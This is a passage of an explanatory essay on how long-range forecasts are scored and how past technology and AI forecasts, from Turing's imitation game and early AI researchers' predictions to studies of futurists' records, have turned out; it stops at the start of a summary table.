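# Long-range AI forecasts: why dates fail and when the broad outline of technological change can be predicted

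## What a long-range forecast claims and how it is scored

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will be true ten or more years from now. Governments and companies rely on it when they plan power stations, pensions or research programmes. Since 1950 researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), usually by naming a year in which machines will match people. Most of the predicted years that have already passed were wrong, at first because forecasters expected too much too soon and lately often because they expected too little. Over the same decades, scientists and engineers predicted some very large changes long in advance, such as global warming and the falling cost of computing, and were roughly right about their size. These forecasts did better partly because of their subjects and partly because of what the forecasters committed themselves to.

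In 1972, four systems scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a book of computer scenarios for the world economy. According to Resilience's *The Limits to Growth at 50* (2022), they projected that carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000 if trends continued. In the Mauna Loa record published by NOAA (2024), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the yearly average rose from 327.5 ppm in 1972 to 369.7 in 2000. It was just under 380 in 2005 and passed it in 2006. The projected date was therefore about six years too early, but anyone who had planned for CO2 to keep rising at an increasing rate would have planned well.

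The other forecast comes from *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gordon and Helmer asked a panel of experts when "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive, and the median answer was an even chance by 1975. Without the year, that answer claims little more than that weather forecasting will some day be reliable.

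The CO2 projection works as an *outline forecast*, which predicts that a change will come and gives its direction and rough size, but not a narrow date. The weather answer is a *date forecast*, which states when something will cross a given threshold, either as a single year or as probabilities spread over years. An *AI timeline* is a date forecast for a stated level of AI capability.

### Direction, size, date and form

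A forecast can specify the direction of a change, its size, its date and the form it will take, and can be right about some of these and wrong about others. The 1972 forecast was right that CO2 would rise, but it put the rise at about 52 ppm when the actual rise was 42, an overestimate of about a quarter. When a quantity grows steadily, an error in size is also an error in date. CO2 was rising by about 2 ppm a year after 2000, so a 10 ppm error amounts to about five years.

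The form a technology will take is the easiest part of a forecast to get wrong. Another forecast from 1964 predicted that a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. It was right that people would get wide access to stored information, but they got it through a network of many computers with no central store.

Forecasts that depend on conditions are harder to score. The CO2 figure assumed that trends would continue, but growth in world energy production slowed from 5.4% a year between 1960 and 1972 to about 2% a year after 1973, by Resilience's figures. A lenient judge could therefore call the projection untested. For a reader in 1972 who wanted to know what was coming, it was still a miss, because that reader had to assume something about energy use.

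### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A careful date forecast includes probabilities. Gordon and Helmer asked each panel member how likely an invention was to be in use within each of several periods, from the mid-1960s to beyond 2013. From the answers, they worked out the year by which that person gave it a 50% chance. This is the person's *median date*, the number that surveys of AI researchers most often report. A forecaster whose median date is 1975 also gives a 50% chance that the invention won't be in use by then, so its arrival in 1985 would not by itself prove the forecaster wrong.

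The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance:

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the same term for the "no" outcome, which doubles all these numbers.)

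Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60% would do best by reporting 100%.

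*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% occur. A forecaster can easily be calibrated by always repeating the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If one laboratory invention in ten reaches the market within a decade, a forecaster who gives every invention a 10% chance will be calibrated but will not help anyone identify the inventions that will succeed. Scorers therefore also look at *discrimination*, or *resolution*, which is how well the forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not.

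Both measures need many forecasts. The arrival of human-level AI is one event, so it will provide little evidence about the calibration of anyone who gave a date for it. Collecting timelines from a thousand researchers does not solve this, because they have read the same papers and will tend to make the same errors.

### Why old forecasts teach less than hoped

One way to judge long-range forecasting is to check forecasts whose dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust its own predictions. He searched for systematic studies of old long-range forecasts, commissioned a new one, and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from any of them. The reasons for this difficulty matter because later sections draw on similar studies.

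The most basic problem in scoring a forecast is vague wording. In the data-storage forecast, one of Muehlhauser's examples, "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the internet passed those marks in different decades. Nothing in the text shows which number was meant, so the forecast can be scored as either on time or late.

Summaries can make this worse. The collection that Muehlhauser used lists the weather item as a forecast that reliable weather forecasts will be in use "between 1972 and 1988". Those years match Gordon and Helmer's quartiles. A quarter of the panel gave an even-odds year before 1972, and a quarter gave one after 1988. The range therefore measures how far the experts disagreed about that year, not how confident any of them was. The consensus that the organisers put back to the panel was looser, "Not within 5 but within 35 years".

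Gordon and Helmer knew that wording was a problem and rewrote several items between rounds. The panel's median date for drugs to control personality was 2050. After Gordon and Helmer reworded the item to ask about widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs with specific psychological effects, the median was 2000, a large shift for a question that was supposed to be about the same invention. They only conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the spread of answers, and were even less sure that it had moved the median, because the sample was small and the panel's membership had changed.

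A precisely worded forecast can't be scored if nobody kept the figures needed to check it. In 1967 someone forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15 rather than 14. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 was similarly hard to check, because the available counts covered other years.

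A forecast also needs a numerical probability before anyone can compute a Brier score or test the forecaster's calibration. Most past forecasters left out their confidence or expressed it in words such as "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. If half of a person's predictions come true, that person was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence in each prediction, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

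Even a precise, checkable and correct forecast may have been easy to make. Judging its difficulty requires comparing it with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were often missing, though for a few forecasts they can be made now.

A straight line through the average CO2 concentrations for 1962 and 1972 reaches 353 ppm in 2000, which is 17 ppm too low. *The Limits to Growth* was closer, at 10 ppm too high, because it correctly predicted that the rise would speed up.

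In 1980 a US presidential panel forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, drawing on three years of work by 13 government agencies, as Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* reported. The World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World* gives 6.16 billion for 2000, and the total passed 6.35 billion between 2002 and 2003. The forecast was therefore about 0.19 billion, or 3%, too high. That is a small error over two decades, but a straight line through the 1970 and 1975 figures is about as accurate, giving 5.97 billion, which is about 0.19 billion too low.

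| Quantity in 2000 | Forecast | Actual | Straight line from earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 (made in 1972) | 380 ppm | 369.7 ppm | 353 ppm |
| World population (made in 1980) | 6.35 billion | 6.16 billion | 5.97 billion |

Choosing a baseline requires judgement. If the population baseline extends the 1970–75 growth rate, about 2% a year, instead of the number of people added each year, it becomes 6.65 billion, and the agencies' forecasts easily beat it. These figures use today's revised data, which differ slightly from what forecasters had then. For CO2, the two methods give nearly the same baseline, so the credit for those forecasts is more secure.

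Who picks the examples also matters. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with each side listing the hits or failures that suit it. Either side could use the same forecast of atmospheric CO2. A paper by the climate scientist J. S. Sawyer, quoted by Common Dreams (2014), cites an estimate by the scientist Bolin of about 400 ppm by 2000. Bolin was right that CO2 would rise, but his estimate was 30 ppm too high, and the Mauna Loa average did not pass 400 ppm until 2015.

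Forecasters may not have been trying very hard, either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, and few studies had people compete on the same questions. Some that did plan a check used scoring rules under which forecasters could expect to score better by giving probabilities they didn't believe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one exception. On 1 January 2018 he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, running to 2050, and promised to score them every year. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) gives the first results. RAND also looked back at its 1964 panel, but only after 56 years, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020).

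If one group of forecasters does better than another, it is hard to tell whether its method was better, its members were better informed or they were lucky. Separating these explanations would call for an experiment that assigned people to methods at random, gave them the same questions and waited ten years or more.

The closest thing to a sound test of long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts questions about world politics with fixed answer options, some reaching 25 years ahead. The fixed options let him compare the experts with random guessing, which is right half the time on a two-option question and a third of the time on a three-option question. Hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he first published results in 2005. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) have since scored more of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts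 of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and found that whether experts had an advantage depended heavily on the topic. It is unclear how far these results apply to technology, because forecasters can count past cases when asked whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons but may have none to count when asked about a machine that nobody has built.

### Why "human-level AI" is hard to score

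Forecasts about AI have most of these problems, above all vague wording. Muehlhauser lists a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true if "high-IQ" only means excelling at a classic test of cleverness, but it failed if the machine also had to hold a conversation or run an office.

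*Human-level AI* here means AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, but each survey words it differently. The group AI Impacts asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most non-physical work. By these definitions, AGI could arrive before HLMI, for example if no robot could yet install a kitchen. Such differences in wording have moved survey answers by decades.

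The date a forecaster gives depends heavily on whether the definition requires machines to do every task or only most of them. Machines improve unevenly, and outdid people at arithmetic in the 1940s but at chess half a century later. A definition that requires every task is met only when machines can do the last one. If machines had a 90% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2040, independently of the others, they would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of mastering all ten by then and a 93% chance of mastering at least eight. Real tasks are not independent, because one advance can make several of them possible, and this narrows the gap. Even so, two forecasters who agree about every task could give median dates many years apart if one is asked about "all" tasks and the other about "most".

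One way around the problem is to name judges in advance. Open Philanthropy's text describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. The same could be done for human-level AI, at some expense. The forecaster would then have to predict both AI progress and the judges' decisions, including whether people who have lived with capable AI for twenty years will still mean the same thing by "human-level".

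## How technology forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

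According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed. The rule was fairly strict, since a forecast that seven judges called "Okay" and one called "Not Yet" would have failed.

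The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a lasting trend to extend.

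Other fields had trends too, but those trends did not last. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that projecting the pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were feasible, but people did not want them.

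Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the items on their list of a hundred "very likely" innovations. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds that could run as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so the "very likely" ones must have seemed likelier than that. This counts against the possibility, which Muehlhauser considers, that they only meant each item had a good chance. A forecaster who gave all hundred a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

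### Scoring forecasts by their dates

A single book's forecasts may be unusually good or bad, so *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on many sources. It used 310 forecasts that researchers had managed to check for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

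Fye and colleagues scored each forecast by its date and allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and a 20-year forecast was allowed six years either side. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38–39% of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those reaching eleven years or more. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts longer than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure covers forecasts of roughly 11 to 20 years.

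A larger version of the project checked 1,055 forecasts, and short-range ones again did better. Carie Mullins, who had worked on both versions, then carried out the study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She took 769 forecasts made ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, *The Year 2000* and Gordon and Helmer's RAND report. The forecasts ranged from population and energy to technology. Her team could check 435 of them, and she analysed 423 after dropping twelve with extreme date errors.

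By the same 30% rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded. The success rate did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond 20. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues had found.

The choice of documents probably explains much of this difference. Open Philanthropy picked them partly for their analytical rigour, but their accuracy still varied widely. Two NASA reports had 34 hits out of 65, while Gordon and Helmer's panel and scenarios had 11 out of 61. NASA had the advantage of building much of the technology in the field it was forecasting.

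This variation also makes it hard to compare forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16%, but the gap may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panel, whose questions included drugs to control personality, a harder subject to forecast than the world's population in 2000.

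Open Philanthropy found another problem after the study was finished. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, even when the forecaster was predicting a quantity. The 1972 forecast of 380 ppm of CO2 by 2000 therefore gets 8.4 years of leeway, and it counts as a success because the concentration passed 380 ppm in 2006. A growing quantity will usually reach the predicted level eventually, and under this rule much of the delay is not counted as error. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

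### Military technology in 2020

Forecasts of military technology scored much higher in a study by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about 2020 from material published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, giving part credit when a technology did some of what the forecaster had described. The average score was 0.76.

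The score is high partly because of the test they applied. They counted a forecast as fully correct if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified version of the system, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. The technology did not have to be in wide use, and it could arrive early without penalty. This test mostly measures whether something would exist by a deadline, whereas Fye and colleagues required it to arrive near a particular year.

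| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | up to 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | part of 310 | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 423 | 10 or more | Same rule, or the forecaster's own range | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | about 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with part credit | 76% (average score) |

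The Army scientists also scored statements about gathering and handling information much higher than statements about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.87 against 0.65). They rated 36 of the 38 information statements at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 statements about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

Forecasts about weapons fired directly at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted each other, so some of them had to be wrong. The novelist Ralph Peters put high-power lasers and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while the analyst Michael O'Hanlon said that neither weapon would be available on ground or air platforms.

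Kott and Perconti consider the most serious limitation of their study to be that it did not count technologies that appeared but that no one on their list had forecast. A forecaster could score well by naming only weapons already in development and still leave an army exposed to surprises. The study also had no baseline, such as an ordinary officer's guesses in 1995, to show how hard the 81 forecasts were to get right.

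### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Much of the argument about long-range forecasting concerns well-known individuals. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered people who thought past failures were a reason to dismiss his claims about advanced AI and the coming century. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions.

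Arb searched only their non-fiction and covered about a third of it, in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. The table gives the results for predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky reports the share of clear cases that were correct, and the last column gives the share correct when unclear cases count as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Right among clear cases | Right among all |
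|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's record impressed Karnofsky. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad. Only 1 of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions that could be clearly scored came true, and some of his hits were very easy, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Clarke got 14 of 24 difficult predictions right.

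Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, judged forecasters much more harshly after scoring predictions by people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made too few checkable predictions for Luu to give a percentage.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of people. Luu's list is mostly people known for bold claims about the future, many of whom expected exponential progress to continue almost everywhere. Luu also scored a few people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, but picked them from memory and warns that this introduces bias. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. That approach is good for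 winning bets, but someone using it in 1964 would not have predicted that people would read on phones.

The choice of forecasters cannot explain all the variation, because assessments of Kurzweil alone differ widely. Peter Diamandis, an admirer, credited him with 86% accuracy, while Luu got 7% from a list that Diamandis had cited. Karnofsky cites two larger checks of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 almost three times as many were false as true.

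Vague predictions give scorers a lot of freedom. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions across all three writers were difficult, about technology and clearly dated. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear. The favourable record is therefore mostly evidence about predicting broad outlines, and provides little evidence about predicting dates.

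Luu handled vagueness differently, by not scoring the writers John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler and by skipping Kaku's statements that something "may" happen. Many of the remaining predictions had deadlines. Dixon, for example, predicted that "paper-thin display sheets" would be in significant use by 2005. A forecaster can miss such a deadline and still be right about where the technology is heading.

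Assessors can disagree even when they use the same text and nearly the same scoring rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of them matched predictions that Arb had scored, and the two sets of scores agreed on seven. The sample is tiny, but disagreement on three predictions in ten would be enough to make a mediocre record look respectable.

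Luu also judged the reasoning behind the forecasts. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but he reasoned that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Larger portable disks and tape already existed, and people later chose online backup because it was convenient. Kurzweil based a forecast of rapidly rising life expectancy on a claimed gain of "almost a half a year every year", but Luu found that the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

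Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions that often come true, and the records of Asimov and Clarke suggest that they can. Luu asked whose next prediction to trust, and a past prediction that came true by luck, despite bad reasoning, is little help in deciding that. The low scores Luu gave are a good reason to distrust a futurist who applies one big idea to every subject. They are a weaker reason to distrust forecasters who know a single field well, and Luu found that such people did better.

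### Whether long-range forecasts do worse than chance

Fye and colleagues concluded that the 14% success rate of long-term forecasts was worse than random guessing. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes them as finding statistical evidence for this. It is not obvious, though, what would count as a random guess about when a technology will arrive.

Mullins modeled guessing for the 2018 study and calculated a success rate of 21%. In her model, the guesser picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead, and the event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. The average guess is 18.5 years ahead, so the 30% rule gives it a window about 11 years wide. That window covers 19% of the span, which is close to her result.

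In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser writes that he does not find either study's null models convincing, but he does not explain why. There are at least two reasons to doubt Mullins's version. She got the 59 years by adding the longest forecast in the trimmed sample to the largest permitted date error, and doubling that span would halve the guesser's success rate. She also assumed that every event happens eventually, but 187 of the 423 had not happened. If the same share of the guesser's events had not happened, its success rate would drop from 21% to about 12%. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed sample, which is worse than chance if the guesser's rate is 21% and better if it is 12%.

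Mullins made the opposite mistake by concluding that every method beat guessing. Her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and the lack of such a result for the experts does not mean they were better than guessing. The four other methods with reasonably large samples scored between 31% and 49%, well above her benchmark.

Chance is easier to define for questions with fixed answers, like Tetlock's. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted that, of 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right, and coin flips would do at least that well only about one time in twenty. But an open-ended claim about a particular invention has no natural 50% benchmark. *Assessing Kurzweil* argues in Kurzweil's defence that even a 30% success rate is well above chance,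 because his predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions.

Tetlock's data on political forecasts provide a larger test. Tarsney points out that expert accuracy in these data stayed significantly above chance. Tetlock has written that it "declined toward chance five years out", and people often repeat this as if accuracy had reached chance.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-changing subjects, which gave the forecasters a better chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods on the topics where specialists had no advantage, so a single rate of decline for all long-range forecasts would be misleading.

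Accuracy also depends on the forecaster, at least over shorter periods. In Tetlock's later tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, people selected for strong records in such tournaments, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Nobody knows whether they would keep that advantage when forecasting 20 years ahead.

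The claim that long-range technology forecasts do worse than chance rests on one sample and a questionable benchmark. Mullins's technology forecasts, scored by the same rule, did more than twice as well as that sample.

### Whether, when and in which fields

Forecasters have generally been better at predicting whether something will happen than when. In Mullins's trimmed sample, 236 of the 423 predicted events (56%) had happened by the time her team checked, but only 152 (36%) happened close enough to the predicted date to count as on time. The second figure cannot exceed the first, because only events that happened can be on time. Still, more than a third of the events that happened fell outside even a generous window around the predicted date.

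Fye and colleagues suggested that experts are best at judging whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at judging when. Mullins's figures do not support the claim about experts. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. These figures do not settle the matter, because the experts were mostly from one panel that was given hard questions, but they do make the suggestion unsafe as a general rule.

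Both research teams also concluded that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's data, this holds only for events that happened. The 187 that had not happened have no date error to average, though many were forecast for 2000 or earlier. Any of those that happen in future will be late, so the forecasts as a whole tended to be too early. *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression from a wider reading of old predictions: futurists judged fairly well what would become feasible, but were often too optimistic about how soon.

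The three science fiction writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. In Arb's clear cases for all three combined, 51% of the predictions about capabilities were right, compared with 35% of those about economic or cultural effects.

The differences between fields are just as large. In Mullins's sample, 56 of 135 population forecasts succeeded, but only 17 of 91 economic ones did. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why from their data. The steady improvement in electronics that Albright described is a plausible reason, and it would also fit the high scores for sensors and communications in the military forecasts. But Albright's forecasts and the military ones together cover 1967 to 2020, when electronics kept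 getting better and cheaper. Their results may reflect this one exceptionally long trend more than anything that makes computing easy to predict.

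## Forecasts of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012

The first well-known forecast about machine intelligence came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years:

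- programmers would have computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or bits
- these computers would play the game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes
- educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The forecast about memory came true on time. The Manchester computer of 1950 stored about 174,000 bits, so Turing was predicting an almost 6,000-fold increase. Personal computers with that much main memory, about 125 megabytes, became common around 2000, as *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out. The computer scientist Jim Gray checked the forecast in *What Next?* (1999), almost exactly when it came due, and called the technology part "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic".

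Turing was less accurate about what a machine would need to play the game. He thought 10⁹ bits of storage would be enough, that computers probably did not need to get any faster, and that the main problem was writing the program. He calculated that sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day could finish it in fifty years. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the programs that eventually passed, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at four bits each would take up more than 1,500 times the storage he had allowed. A smaller program might also pass, so the true requirement is unknown. Turing also suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, as a quicker approach than writing everything by hand. This is closer to how engineers make such programs today.

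Machines passed Turing's imitation game about 25 years later than he expected. As of 2009, the best result was from a program called Elbot, which had convinced 3 of 12 judges that it was human, one judge short of exceeding Turing's 30% threshold. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games. Their study used an easier format, in which the questioner talks to one partner at a time.

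Jones and Bergen then ran the game in Turing's own format, with a person and a machine questioned side by side, and released the results in 2025. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. When the researchers had told the models to play a particular kind of person, questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time after five minutes. Without those instructions, the figures were 36% and 38%, still above Turing's 30%. That threshold was not very high, since questioners picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, a 50-year forecast may be off by 15 years, so Turing's expired in 2015.

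The forecast about public opinion is the hardest to score. Gray wrote in 1999 that few people described computers as intelligent, so the forecast was wrong at its deadline. By the mid-2020s, companies were selling "thinking" models and people casually spoke of chatbots thinking, but anyone who seriously says that machines think can still expect disagreement.

### The first AI researchers

The researchers who founded AI a few years after Turing's forecast often allowed much less time than his half-century. In a November 1957 lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the American AI pioneers Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *1957 when machines that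 think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the predictions.

Simon and Newell had some evidence. Their own program could find proofs in logic, another could tell a handwritten O from an A, and a computer in Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. They warned that successful examples were "still very few", but took these as proof that researchers had solved the problem in principle. They expected the remaining work of improving the programs to go fast.

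The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years after its deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The prediction about the theorem is harder to date. Gray reported in 1999 that computers had solved a few open problems in mathematics, but AI systems did not prove theorems of undisputed importance until the 2020s.

When a philosopher asked Simon in 1998 where he had published the chess prediction, Simon replied in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. This is defensible if they were outline forecasts. The chess grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that a human defeat was inevitable "whether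 the date was 1997 or 2007". But Simon and Newell had written "within ten years" into each prediction, and a computer took four times that long to beat the world chess champion.

Early AI researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. But Deep Blue played great chess by examining 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else.

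Simon's most quoted forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from a 1965 book, though Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. This only partly defends Simon, because he was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, by which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines can do every job. His forecast of what machines would be able to do was wrong on any reading.

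The British mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, and usually gave a range or a probability. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 15 years later since 1959, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 (24 years) than he had in 1959 (20 years). None of his dates came true, though the 1965 forecast is weak evidence about his calibration, because he claimed only slightly better than even odds.

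Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". It had not been by the 1990s, a generation later. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him an even bolder forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

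That quotation may not be genuine. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with the reporter, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article misspells the name of the robot it is about, credits it with abilities it never had, and calls Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying this before 1977. Minsky's 1967 forecast is a fairer test because he wrote it himself.

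In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated from the trend in computing power that a $10 million supercomputer would match the human brain before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power, ten trillion operations a second, well before 2010, but no one could make them do what a brain does.

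| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
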